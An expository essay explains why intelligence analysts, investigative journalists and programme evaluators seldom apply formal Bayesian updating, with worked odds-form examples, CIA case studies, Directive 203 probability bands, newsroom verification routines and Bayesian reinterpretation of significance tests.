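# Why high-stakes practical inference seldom uses formal Bayesian updating

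## What formal Bayesian updating is

Bayes' theorem is a rule of probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives. It calculates the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence from how probable the hypothesis was beforehand and how strongly the evidence favours it over its rivals. The rule comes from an essay by Thomas Bayes, published in 1763, two years after his death. *Beyond getting the numbers right* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and colleagues, 2015) recounts how Bayes' friend Richard Price, who introduced the essay, presented the theorem as a precise measure of the strength of an inductive argument, in contrast to common sense, which he thought vague and often wrong.

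*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) describes Bayesian logic as the dominant standard for judging how well people reason, a role deductive logic used to hold. Several theorems purport to show that a rational agent must obey Bayes' rule. Yet people whose conclusions have serious consequences, such as intelligence analysts, investigative reporters and evaluators of public programmes, rarely calculate with it.

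Even advocates of formal Bayesian updating expect it to be used rarely. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a 1976 account of a CIA project that used Bayes' theorem, reported that readers liked the results but predicted that most of the agency's work would continue "in the traditional mode". The class notes *Lesson plan* warmly recommend the theorem but estimate that people use it qualitatively in more than 99% of cases, because nobody can spend all day calculating. Neither author counted cases, so whether formal updating is rare still needs to be checked for each profession.

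### The rule in odds form

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9: one chance for, nine against. Updating then takes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before the new evidence comes in. A base rate is how often something happens in a reference group. It can inform a prior, but the two are different. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* treats the prior as a person's probability for the hypothesis given everything they knew before the new evidence. Outside textbooks, it is often unclear which base rate is relevant.

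The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1970 conference paper by the CIA analyst Zlotnick, gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If the deployment seems twice as likely given imminent war as given no imminent war, the ratio is 2. To estimate the ratio, an analyst supposes first that war is imminent and then that it is not, and each time asks how likely the deployment would be, rather than asking whether war is coming.

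The posterior odds are the result. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given":

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Formal Bayesian updating, as the term is used here, means writing down the priors and likelihoods as numbers and computing the posterior from them.

### A minister's remark

In an example from Schweitzer's paper, an analyst gives a 10% probability that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Jerusalem Radio then reports that the Israeli finance minister has described the country's economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst judges that such a remark would be 99% probable if Israel were planning the offensive and 80% probable if it were not.

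The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.24 gives odds of about 0.14 to 1, which is a probability of 12%.

Counting cases gives the same answer and makes it easier to see why. Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. Israel is planning an attack in 100 of them, and the minister makes his remark in 99 of those. In the other 900, Israel is not planning an attack, and he makes the remark in 720. He therefore makes the remark in 819 situations, and Israel is planning an attack in 99 of those, or 12%. The remark is almost certain if Israel is planning an attack, but it raises the estimate by only two points because finance ministers usually say such things even when no attack is planned.

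Schweitzer said openly that the 99% and the 80% were educated guesses. This hardly matters for a single item, because if the analyst had written 60% instead of 80%, the answer would have been 15% instead of 12%.

### Chains of evidence, and when multiplication fails

Analysts usually have more than one item of evidence. In formal Bayesian updating, the posterior odds after one item become the prior odds for the next.

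Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction*, an earlier paper on the CIA's experiments, explains the chain with poker chips. One box holds red and blue chips in a ratio of 60 to 40, and another holds them in a ratio of 40 to 60. A gambler draws from one of the boxes without knowing which it is, so he starts at even odds. Each red chip he draws multiplies the odds on the mostly red box by 3/2, and each blue chip multiplies them by 2/3. After 12 reds and 8 blues, the blues cancel eight of the reds, and the remaining four reds give odds of (3/2)⁴, or about 5 to 1. A sample of 56 reds and 44 blues looks nearly balanced, but its surplus of twelve reds gives odds of about 130 to 1.

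Small errors in the inputs build up in the same way. If ten separate items arrive, each as strong as the minister's remark, the analyst's 10% becomes 48%. She would finish at 94% if she had judged each item 60% probable without an attack, and at 14% if she had judged it 95% probable. Reasonable people could hold either of these estimates, or her original one, about a politician's choice of words.

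Straight multiplication also assumes conditional independence, which means that, given a hypothesis, learning one piece of evidence does not change how probable another is. The gambler's draws satisfy this assumption because he returns each chip to the box. Once he knows which box he has, earlier colours don't help him predict the next one. News reports often don't satisfy it. If ten radio stations carry the same speech by the same minister, the analyst has learned only one thing, so her estimate should stay at 12%, but multiplying ten times would raise it to 48%.

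Both CIA authors had working rules against double counting. Zlotnick merged reports that were too closely linked to appraise separately, and Schweitzer asked any analyst who saw two items as overlapping to rate only one.

Items of evidence can also be dependent even when they look separate. Zlotnick imagines a large power that has been threatening a small neighbour and now moves troops towards the border. Taken alone, the movement is good evidence of an invasion. But weeks of warnings, propaganda and military alerts have already ruled out the possibility that the large power means no harm. If it isn't going to invade, it is applying every pressure short of war, and troop movements would be expected then too. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1, so the most alarming report of the crisis barely changes the odds.

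Bayes' theorem can handle all of this in principle. The correct ratio compares how probable the new item is under each hypothesis, *given everything already seen*. This makes the analyst's work harder, because each item can no longer be judged just once and in isolation.

### Three things "Bayesian" can mean

*Lesson plan* lists six things called "Bayesian", from the theorem itself to a theory of the mind. Three senses matter to why people seldom compute Bayesian updates formally.

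Formal updating is the narrowest kind of Bayesian reasoning. People also have informal Bayesian habits, such as starting from base rates, comparing rival explanations and revising by degrees, without calculating. A reporter who asks how often similar tips prove true before getting excited about the latest one has such a habit, and so does an editor who asks what else could explain the documents. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015) defends a similarly broad definition for psychology, under which a person reasons in a Bayesian way by updating a prior with new information "by whatever means".

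In the loosest sense, an agent is as-if Bayesian when its behaviour fits Bayes' theorem, whatever goes on inside it. Philosophers often frame the norm itself this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it as a requirement that a person's degrees of belief change as if the person had followed a certain procedure, so other procedures with the same effect would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) applies the idea to systems as simple as a thermostat and discusses a stricter version, in which a system that seems to have a certain prior should, after new input, seem to have the matching posterior.

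People's choices can fit Bayes' rule without their using it, as an experiment with cards shows. Domurat, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian probability estimates are not necessary to make choices satisfying Bayes' rule*, showed people seven cards with diamonds or stones on their faces and green or yellow backs. The participants then chose between a green and a yellow card, hoping for a diamond. In the first study, their choices fitted Bayes' rule 57% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a second study, the researchers also asked people how they chose, and about a third said they had used a different rule, checking whether a colour was more common among the diamonds or among the stones.

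In a set of seven cards, two show green diamonds, one a yellow diamond, three green stones and one a yellow stone. Bayes' rule compares the share of green cards that are diamonds (2 of 5) with the share of yellow cards that are (1 of 2), and picks yellow. The simpler rule compares the share of diamonds that are green (2 of 3) with the share of stones that are green (3 of 4). Green is more common among the stones, so this rule also picks yellow. With two colours and two kinds of object, the two rules always agree, but someone using the simpler one never works out the probability of a diamond.

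Cruder rules also agree with Bayes' rule fairly often. In simulations by Domurat and colleagues, picking whichever colour most of the diamonds had, and ignoring the stones, matched it in 73% of situations. So even if someone's choices usually match Bayes' rule, that is weak evidence that they used it. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that some popular rules of thumb, such as tallying the points for and against, are mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. Calling these rules Bayesian stretches the word a long way, since hardly anyone would defend such a prior. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* objects that, in neuroscience, saying the brain behaves as if it were Bayesian explains nothing about mechanism. The objection is fair when someone offers the phrase as an explanation, but weaker when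 they only want to describe what an agent does.

Stating a numerical probability is none of these three things. Schweitzer's project printed two kinds of chart, one showing probabilities computed from the evidence and the other the analysts' hunches on a related question, and both used percentages. A forecaster who says "70%" may have computed it, reasoned towards it informally or relied on a hunch, and the number looks the same in each case.

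### Four ways to check a set of probabilities

Since the number alone does not reveal how someone reached it, researchers rely on tests of the numbers themselves.

Degrees of belief are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who breaks those rules by being 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its opposite. If those figures are also the prices at which she will bet, she pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses $5 whatever happens. Coherent beliefs can still be unreasonable, since someone can coherently be 99% sure that the moon is made of cheese and 1% sure that it isn't.

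Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Testing calibration takes many forecasts. As Schweitzer observed, an analyst's estimate of 10% isn't necessarily wrong just because the event happens the next day. A calibrated forecast can also be useless. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

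The Brier score penalises uninformative forecasts as well as miscalibrated ones. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, gave the score its name. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning averages 0.21, while one who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one averages 0.01.

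The martingale property says that a Bayesian's expected future probability equals her present one. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) puts it informally as the principle that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a belief update in advance. Before switching on the radio, the analyst at 10% should expect to hear the minister's remark with a probability of about 82%, and hearing it would take her to 12%. If the minister stays silent, which has a probability of about 18%, she should fall to roughly 0.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to her current 10%.

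This is easy to violate by accident. Schweitzer noticed that reports tend to cover events and changes, so analysts are rarely told that nothing happened. If an analyst updates on every ominous remark and never on a silence, their probability will drift upwards in a way that anyone watching could predict. Where it seemed necessary, Schweitzer partly corrected for this by adding an item on how likely it was that *only* these events would occur under each hypothesis.

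Evidence sometimes keeps favoring one side, so a run of revisions in one direction does not by itself violate the property. Predictable revisions across many questions are a warning sign, though they may come from badly chosen priors as well as from bad updating. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies the property to patients' risk estimates after test results and calls it an idealization that estimated risks do not meet exactly.

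### Why people might not compute

People often struggle with the arithmetic of Bayesian updating. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites estimates that about 4% of people solve textbook problems stated in probabilities, rising to around 24% when the same problems are stated as counts. But a computer can do the arithmetic, as in the tests Zlotnick described in 1970, where analysts supplied only the likelihood ratios and a computer updated the odds. If people still don't use formal updating when a computer does the arithmetic, something other than its difficulty must be stopping them.

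One possible explanation is that the inputs to formal updating are unavailable. Analysts who identify military units from photographs can count how often ten tanks appear with each type of known unit, but nobody has comparable records of how finance ministers phrase their statements. If this is the main obstacle, formal updating should be common where good frequency data exist and rare elsewhere.

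It may also be that rough inputs are available but the calculation does not help, because careful people weigh the same evidence just as well without it. If so, trials that compare the two methods should find little difference in accuracy.

Or the obstacle may be institutional. An agency or newspaper may have no use for a number that critics can later check against the outcome, and may reward a persuasive account instead. If so, formal updating should become more common where someone tracks the accuracy of estimates, and should decline when the people who sponsored it leave.

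The last possible explanation is that people already use informal habits or rules of thumb that usually reach the same conclusions as formal updating. Adding the calculation would then change few conclusions, and its rarity would do little harm.

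## How intelligence analysts and journalists reach conclusions

Intelligence analysts and investigative reporters both draw conclusions from the accounts of people who may be mistaken or lying. Each profession has a routine for this, with rules about sources, several rounds of checking and final wording, but neither routine includes formal Bayesian updating.

### Grading a raw report

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, use a hypothetical case to show where an American analyst starts. A source of doubtful reliability tells a case officer, who collects reports from human sources, that Saudi Arabia is about three years from building a nuclear bomb. Under the 2006 US Army manual they examine, the report then gets a letter from A to F for the source's traits, such as trustworthiness and competence, and a number from 1 to 6 for the information. The numbers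 run from 1 ("confirmed") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for reports whose truth nobody can judge.

The Saudi report would get a poor number, because graders mark down information that no other source confirms or that conflicts with what they already have. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this undervalues surprising information. The Saudi report could overturn a settled view, whereas a similar report about Iran would hardly change anyone's mind, since US agencies had watched Iran's nuclear programme for years.

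In Bayesian terms, the number grade combines the prior, which is how probable a Saudi bomb seemed before the report, with the likelihood ratio, which is the strength of the report. If an analyst receives a report graded 5 and discounts it again because she too finds a Saudi bomb improbable, she counts the same background knowledge twice.

Grades also affect which reports go further. In 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a warning from his Peruvian counterpart that Japan planned to attack Hawaii. The US Navy traced the story to the Peruvian's chef and discarded it. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that nobody should have raised the alarm on a chef's word, but they object that once an agency throws such reports away, nobody can find out whether there were several.

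Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 1% probability, and each rumour of an attack is three times as probable if one is coming as if none is. One rumour raises her estimate to about 3%, which is too low to justify mobilising. Five independent rumours raise it to about 71%, but if all five came from the same source, it should stay at 3%. An office that discards each rumour on arrival cannot tell whether it has received several independent rumours or one rumour repeated.

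### Drafting and coordination

If the Saudi report survives, an analyst may use it in a draft. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for finished work in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and assess plausible alternatives. They must also explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones and, where appropriate, name developments that would change it. To assess alternatives, some analysts use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they score each item of evidence against each explanation.

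Most of this list would be familiar to a Bayesian, since it includes considering rival hypotheses and revising judgments in light of evidence. But the directive contains no procedure for combining the evidence, so analysts do that in their heads.

Her managers then review the draft, and analysts in other offices "coordinate" on it by proposing changes and deciding whether to endorse the result. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) introduces and reprints an essay about this stage by Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher. Davis thought review usually improved a paper, but he also collected cases in which it removed the most valuable part.

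Several months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that the familiar obstacles no longer kept German reunification off the agenda. His colleagues each asked for small changes to prevent overstatement or misreading. A senior reviewer then removed almost all of the argument from the key judgements, leaving it only deep in the text. In 1983, another analyst had concluded that strikes and riots pointed to substantial instability in the Soviet Union. CIA experts spent nearly six months weakening that paper and then still declined to endorse it.

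Each objection in such a case may be reasonable, but when colleagues who have read the same cables and hold the same picture of a country agree, their objections are not independent pieces of evidence.

Davis also shows how a group can fail to revise at all. A supervisor whose analysts missed the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 told him that they had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it came, they decided to wait for a second, and then for a third, and by then the war had begun. A Bayesian would have raised the probability of an attack a little at each sign, even if no single one justified an alarm.

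These cases are recollections, many from a course Davis taught on intelligence successes and failures, and he warned that anecdotes are no substitute for systematic surveys. Nobody knows how many eccentric drafts reviewers were right to tone down.

### Seven bands of likelihood

By the end of coordination, the agencies have to agree on how probable the judgement is. For any expression of likelihood, Directive 203 requires one of two sets of terms:

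| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed this version in January 2015. Later technical amendments concern an ombuds office and annual training. *Intelligence Community Directives*, ODNI's official list, still includes the 2015 version.

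The probability bands behind analysts' standard terms are too wide to record most updates. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 can move an estimate from the bottom of the band to the top without changing the word. In Schweitzer's example, the Israeli finance minister's remark raised the probability of an offensive from 10% to 12%, which would have left the estimate at "very unlikely". An analyst who revised by small, correct steps would therefore publish the same word for months and then change it suddenly.

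Verbal terms obscure more important differences at the low end of the probability scale. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that, in estimates throughout the Cold War, analysts called a Soviet attack unlikely without saying how unlikely. A yearly risk of 1% would have justified very different policies from a yearly risk of 0.01%. The official scale has no term for anything below 1%.

Analysts don't naturally speak in these terms either. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, showed 26 British analysts 11 discs, each with a different share painted black, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black. Together they used 145 different phrases. They used "possible" for anything from 10% to 60%. None used "roughly even chance" or "roughly even odds", the American terms for the middle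 of the scale, or "realistic possibility", which British defence intelligence then used for 25% to 50%. Dhami had not asked them to follow an official list, so her study doesn't show whether they could. The sample was also small and came from one organisation.

### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts may also give an estimate a confidence level of high, moderate or low. This level describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and is separate from the likelihood of the event. Under Directive 203, analysts must not put the two in the same sentence.

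The distinction between likelihood and confidence makes sense in Bayesian terms. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias, and treats every possible bias as equally probable, gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss. If it lands heads, she should give heads 67% on the next. Someone who has already seen 50 heads and 50 tails also gives heads 50%, but another head moves her only to 50.5%. They start with the same likelihood, but the second person has far more confidence in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend stating both likelihood and confidence, so that a policymaker can tell when waiting for more intelligence could change the estimate.

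In practice, analysts often confuse how probable something is with how confident they are in that judgement. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained the difference at the front but then, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, used "confidence" 19 times in the key judgements to express probability. It stated with moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, and a reader could not tell whether the chance that Iran had restarted it was nearer 20% or 60%.

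The separate-sentence rule was meant to fix this, but an internal paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), with information up to April 2019, concluded that it had not. Most agencies accepted the three levels but disagreed about the criteria for each, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". In the paper's example of the two scales conflicting, an analyst says that an invasion is almost certain and then that she has low confidence in that judgement, which makes no sense. The paper's options included better guidance, reworking the concept and abandoning confidence levels.

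### What the archive shows

Friedman and Zeckhauser also made the best available count of what analysts wrote, by reading 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. These estimates are the most formal papers the US agencies produce, and they draw on reporting from across the agencies.

Only 16 of the 379 estimates, or 4%, expressed probability numerically, even counting phrases such as "close to even". More than half, 200, examined a single possibility without explaining any alternative. Another 70 discussed a range of outcomes without saying, even in words, how probable each one was. Friedman and Zeckhauser single out one estimate, on the 1990 crisis in the Soviet Union, for setting out four scenarios with a rough probability for each. They note in a footnote that a 1992 estimate on Russia also gave numbers for three or more outcomes.

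The count covers only the numbers printed in the estimates, and analysts could have done Bayesian calculations privately before publication. The sample also ends two decades before the present scale took effect. Still, the count shows that analysts did not routinely use formal updating to present their conclusions in these estimates.

There is less evidence about current practice. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework. The piece proposes four probability bands instead of seven, arguing that analysts cannot make distinctions as fine as five percentage points and would use a simpler scale more often.

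Dhami found that her analysts used about ten phrases each, and she suggested the opposite, that the official lists could be longer, with bands of equal width. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask why analysts do not simply report a probability, since they must estimate one before they can choose a word. Analysts could perhaps round it to the nearest five points, and more finely when it is small. Four bands make the most sense if the aim is to get analysts to use the scale at all. But they would make it even harder to see estimates change as evidence arrives, because more of the updating would take place inside a single band.

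### Why analysts prefer words

Dhami reports that Canadian analysts gave a colleague three reasons for avoiding numbers: they found it hard to calculate a figure for such events, they worried that a figure would suggest more precision than they had, and they feared that managers would use the figures to score them. The first reason fits the view that the inputs to Bayes' theorem are missing, and the third fits the view that institutions discourage checkable claims.

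American intelligence agencies grade their analytic papers, but seldom for accuracy. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how ODNI reviewers score a random sample of papers each year, from 0 to 3 on each of the directive's tradecraft standards. They normally leave out the accuracy standard because it is hard to judge. An analyst can therefore earn full marks for sourcing, argument and treatment of alternatives even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

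In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, 3 incorrect and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". The committee admitted that it had sometimes worded judgements vaguely enough to allow itself a wide margin of error. The tally also left out the two worst failures of the period, over the Berlin blockade and the invasion of South Korea, because the committee had issued no warning that could be marked wrong.

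Vague wording caused part of that difficulty, and a poor scoring rule can make the wording worse. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine an analyst who thinks Syria's president has a 60% chance of surviving the year. If her agency awards a point for each correct call, she expects 0.6 points from predicting survival. If it instead awards the probability she gave to the actual outcome, an honest 60–40 forecast earns 0.52 points on average, while claiming certainty that he will survive still earns 0.6. The Brier score removes this incentive to overclaim, because her honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24, against 0.40 for claiming certainty.

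### A disputed claim in a newsroom

A reporter faces many of the same problems but has to produce something different. In an invented case, a site manager tells a newspaper that a housing company fitted a tower block with fire doors that it knew had failed a safety test. The company has always said that the doors passed.

A second source's value to a reporter depends on how that person knows. If a site manager says a test failed, an engineer who saw it fail adds a great deal, but a colleague who heard about it from the manager adds almost nothing. The same caution applies to reports in other newspapers. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) examined 2,207 articles in the British press and found that 60% relied wholly or mainly on news agency copy or public relations material. A claim that appears in four papers may therefore have a single origin.

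The reporter next applies likelihood-ratio reasoning to documents and photographs, without calculating the ratios. A test certificate marked "fail" would be very improbable if the doors had passed, unless someone forged it, so the reporter asks who else received a copy and whether the reference number matches others from the same laboratory. If the site manager supplies a photograph of the doors, the reporter can use open sources to establish where it comes from, by searching online for earlier copies and comparing the windows, the stairwell and the view outside with street-level and satellite pictures. A matching unusual mural is much stronger evidence of the location than a matching ordinary window, because thousands of buildings have the same window.

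The reporter then asks the company to respond to the allegation. A bare denial is weak evidence, since the company would probably deny the story whether or not it was true. A second certificate showing that the doors passed a later test could lead her to drop the story. But she asks partly out of fairness, and would owe the company a chance to reply even if she were already certain.

Finally, a lawyer reads the draft. In England, a newspaper that pleads truth as a defence to libel must prove on the balance of probabilities that the story is substantially true. In the United States, a public official who sues must show that the paper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. So the lawyer asks what the paper could prove in court and whether its notes would show that it took care. If the engineer will speak only anonymously, his evidence may be useless to the defence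 even if it completely convinces the editor.

Research on newsrooms suggests that reporters apply these checks unevenly. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, Tuchman (1972) observed that when newspaper reporters could not establish whether a politician's claim was true before the deadline, they quoted it and found an opponent to contradict it. This protected them from criticism but left readers to work out who was right. For *Verification as a Strategic Ritual*, Shapiro, Brin and colleagues (2013) interviewed Canadian newspaper journalists about how they had checked particular stories. The journalists carefully checked small, easily verified facts, such as names, but were less strict about larger, vaguer claims unless these were defamatory. A Bayesian who wanted to know whether a story was true would usually put more effort into checking the larger claims than the small facts.

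### Publishing at a threshold

An editor has to publish the fire-door story, hold it or drop it. The probability that the story is true can inform that choice but not settle it. Suppose publishing the story does good B if it is true and harm C if it is false, and holding it does neither. The editor should then publish if the probability that it is true exceeds C / (B + C). If the harm would be nine times the good, the threshold is 90%.

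The formula explains much of what editors do, although they do not calculate it. They demand more evidence for an accusation of crime than for a report of a delayed train, because C is larger. Once a story is clearly over the threshold, another source would not change the decision to publish, so there is little reason to estimate whether the story's probability of being true is 95% or 98%. A reporter can also get over the threshold by weakening the claim. "Two former employees say the doors failed" may be safe to print when "the doors failed" is not, although libel law gives only limited protection to a newspaper that repeats someone else's accusation.

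Newsrooms publish some probabilities, notably from statistical election models. But if an investigation reported a 92% chance that a named company had endangered its tenants, the company would suffer much of the damage of a full accusation, and readers would have no way to tell how the paper had reached that figure. Nobody seems to have counted how often reporters calculate probabilities privately, so the claim that they seldom do is inferred from their usual routines, which include no such step.

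Some parts of both routines serve purposes that Bayes' theorem doesn't address. The theorem can't determine whether an accused person deserves a chance to respond, whether to withhold a decisive detail because it would identify the source, or who should answer for a mistake. When several agencies coordinate on an estimate, they share responsibility for its mistakes, whether or not coordination makes it more accurate.

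### Do the routines work?

Defenders of these routines can point to the errors they prevent. Asking how a source knows something reveals when sources are repeating one another. Outside readers catch weak arguments, and a request for comment can bring out a document that the reporter lacked. A written argument also lets a policymaker or an editor challenge a particular step, which is hard to do when they are given only a number. Davis compared analysis based on an expert's settled picture of a country to nuclear power stations, which are excellent at production "in between meltdowns". He believed that such analysis usually produced satisfactory judgements, because events usually continue as before.

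The case against these informal methods rests on their serious failures. In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, 42 paragraphs supported the judgement that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. The dissent on the nuclear programme took up a two-paragraph box. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain that the estimate gave no indication of how likely it was that the programmes had continued. A CIA weapons analyst later acknowledged that he had assumed the weapons existed and sifted the evidence expecting to find a case for each suspected system. The estimate was wrong even though it included alternatives, drew on sources and went through review.

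Errors of omission are harder still to find. A newspaper that prints a false accusation will probably hear from a lawyer, but probably nobody will complain if it wrongly drops a true story, so editors learn much more about the first kind of mistake. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when a weak report never reaches an analyst. Routines in both fields are therefore better suited to stopping unsupported claims than to combining weak evidence, and few organisations keep the records that would show how much harm they suffer from failing to combine it.

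### What the paper trail leaves out

Published work is a poor guide to how its authors reasoned. Dhami notes that even when analysts have to produce numerical probabilities, these typically do not appear in the final report. The word "likely" in a report could therefore reflect an analyst's careful revision from a base rate or her manager's preferred wording.

Asking analysts or journalists how they reached a conclusion is of limited help. *Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011), a review of the psychology for the US National Research Council, explains that people do not feel themselves being biased. When they recall how they reached a conclusion, they don't notice the influence of their earlier beliefs, of what their boss wanted, or of the order in which the information arrived. Hindsight distorts memory too. In experiments, people who had read who won an obscure battle between the British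 and the Gurkhas could not set that knowledge aside when they judged how probable each outcome had been. Hindsight can likewise affect a reporter explaining how she verified a prizewinning story, or an analyst recalling a famous failure, because both already know the outcome.

Even an accurate memory might not show whether someone reasoned in a Bayesian way, because the card players studied by Domurat and colleagues often made choices that fitted Bayes' rule while following a different rule. Researchers would need a record, made at the time, of the probabilities people gave before and after each piece of evidence.

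## How program evaluators reach conclusions

A program evaluator tries to find out whether a program caused a change. If teenage pregnancies fall in a town after its schools adopt a new course, the course may have worked, or pregnancies may have been falling everywhere. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know what would have happened without the course, and nobody can observe that.

When a programme reaches many people, evaluators usually compare them with similar people who did not receive it. When there is only one case, such as a campaign to change a national law, they look for evidence they would expect to find if the programme had caused the outcome.

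Unlike most intelligence analysts and reporters, evaluators who use comparison groups have a record of how similar programmes turned out, and they can estimate a prior from it. If missing inputs were the main obstacle to formal Bayesian updating, these evaluators should be using it often.

### Comparison groups and significance tests

In the cleanest design, the evaluator randomly assigns people to a treatment group or a control group, so that only the programme and chance can make the groups' outcomes differ. The impact estimate is the difference between the groups' average outcomes. The evaluator then calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the programme had no effect. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes the typical design as having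 a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter.

Many readers wrongly take a significant result to mean that the programme has a 95% chance of having worked. John Deke, an economist, and Mariel Finucane, a statistician, both at the research company Mathematica, show the error with an example retold in *A Paradigm Shift to Bayesian Methods Could Improve Evidence-Based Decision Making* (Wogan, 2022). A federal grant pays for 100 local programmes against drug dependency. Ten of them reduce dependency by seven percentage points and the other 90 have no effect.

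If evaluators tested all 100 programmes with the typical design, about 8 of the ten effective ones would get a significant result, as would 4.5 of the 90 ineffective ones. About 36% of the significant results would come from programmes that do nothing. (Deke and Finucane give 38%, the result of counting whole programmes, 5 out of 13.) Half of these false alarms would probably make a programme look harmful, since the usual test can detect effects in either direction. Among favourable significant results, 22% would be false alarms, still far above 5%.

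The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same 36% chance that a programme with a significant result doesn't work. A significant result is 80% probable if the programme works and 5% probable if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 16. Prior odds of 1 to 9 that the programme works become 16 to 9, or a 64% probability. If half of all such programmes worked, the same result would raise the probability to 94%. Deke points out that no p-value cutoff can guarantee a 5% rate of false alarms, because that rate depends on how many programmes work.

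Selecting statistically significant results also exaggerates the size of effects. Deke (2024), in *A Strong Case for Rethinking Causal Inference*, simulated 1,000 studies of programmes whose true effects averaged zero. Among the studies with significant favourable results, the estimates averaged 0.31 standard deviations, while the true effects averaged 0.25. He also quotes an analysis of 22 promising education trials, which found that their estimates exaggerated the effects by at least 52% on average.

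### From an estimate to a probability

Deke and Finucane proposed an alternative, BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates), in *Moving Beyond Statistical Significance*, a 2019 Mathematica brief for the US government. An evaluator who uses BASIE runs the same trial and computes the same impact estimate, but then combines the estimate with the results of earlier programmes to calculate the probability that this one worked. This is formal Bayesian updating, applied to a range of possible effect sizes instead of two rival hypotheses.

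In *Bayesian Interpretation*, a webinar for evaluators of teen pregnancy prevention programmes, Deke and Finucane (2022) explained how to interpret results using Bayesian methods. The evaluator first chooses a prior from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In one such analysis, programmes' effects on sexual behaviour averaged only 0.03 standard deviations, with a spread of 0.15 between programmes. With a prior based on these figures, 58% of programmes do some good. Programmes more easily affect outcomes closer to the lessons, such as knowledge of contraception, and the prior for these has an average of 0.16 and a spread of 0.29.

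In one of their invented studies, evaluators randomise 400 students and find that the programme reduced sexual initiation by 0.10 standard deviations. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is also 0.10. The p-value is about 0.32, so evaluators would conventionally report the effect as not significant, and many readers would conclude that the programme had failed.

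To combine the study with the prior, the evaluator weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread:

weight of the study = 1 / 0.10² = 100

weight of the prior = 1 / 0.15² ≈ 44

combined estimate = (100 × 0.10 + 44 × 0.03) / 144 ≈ 0.08

The probability that the programme did some good rises from 58% to 83%, but the probability that it reduced initiation by more than 0.10 standard deviations is only about 40%. Both figures are more useful for deciding whether to keep the programme than the statement that its effect was not significant.

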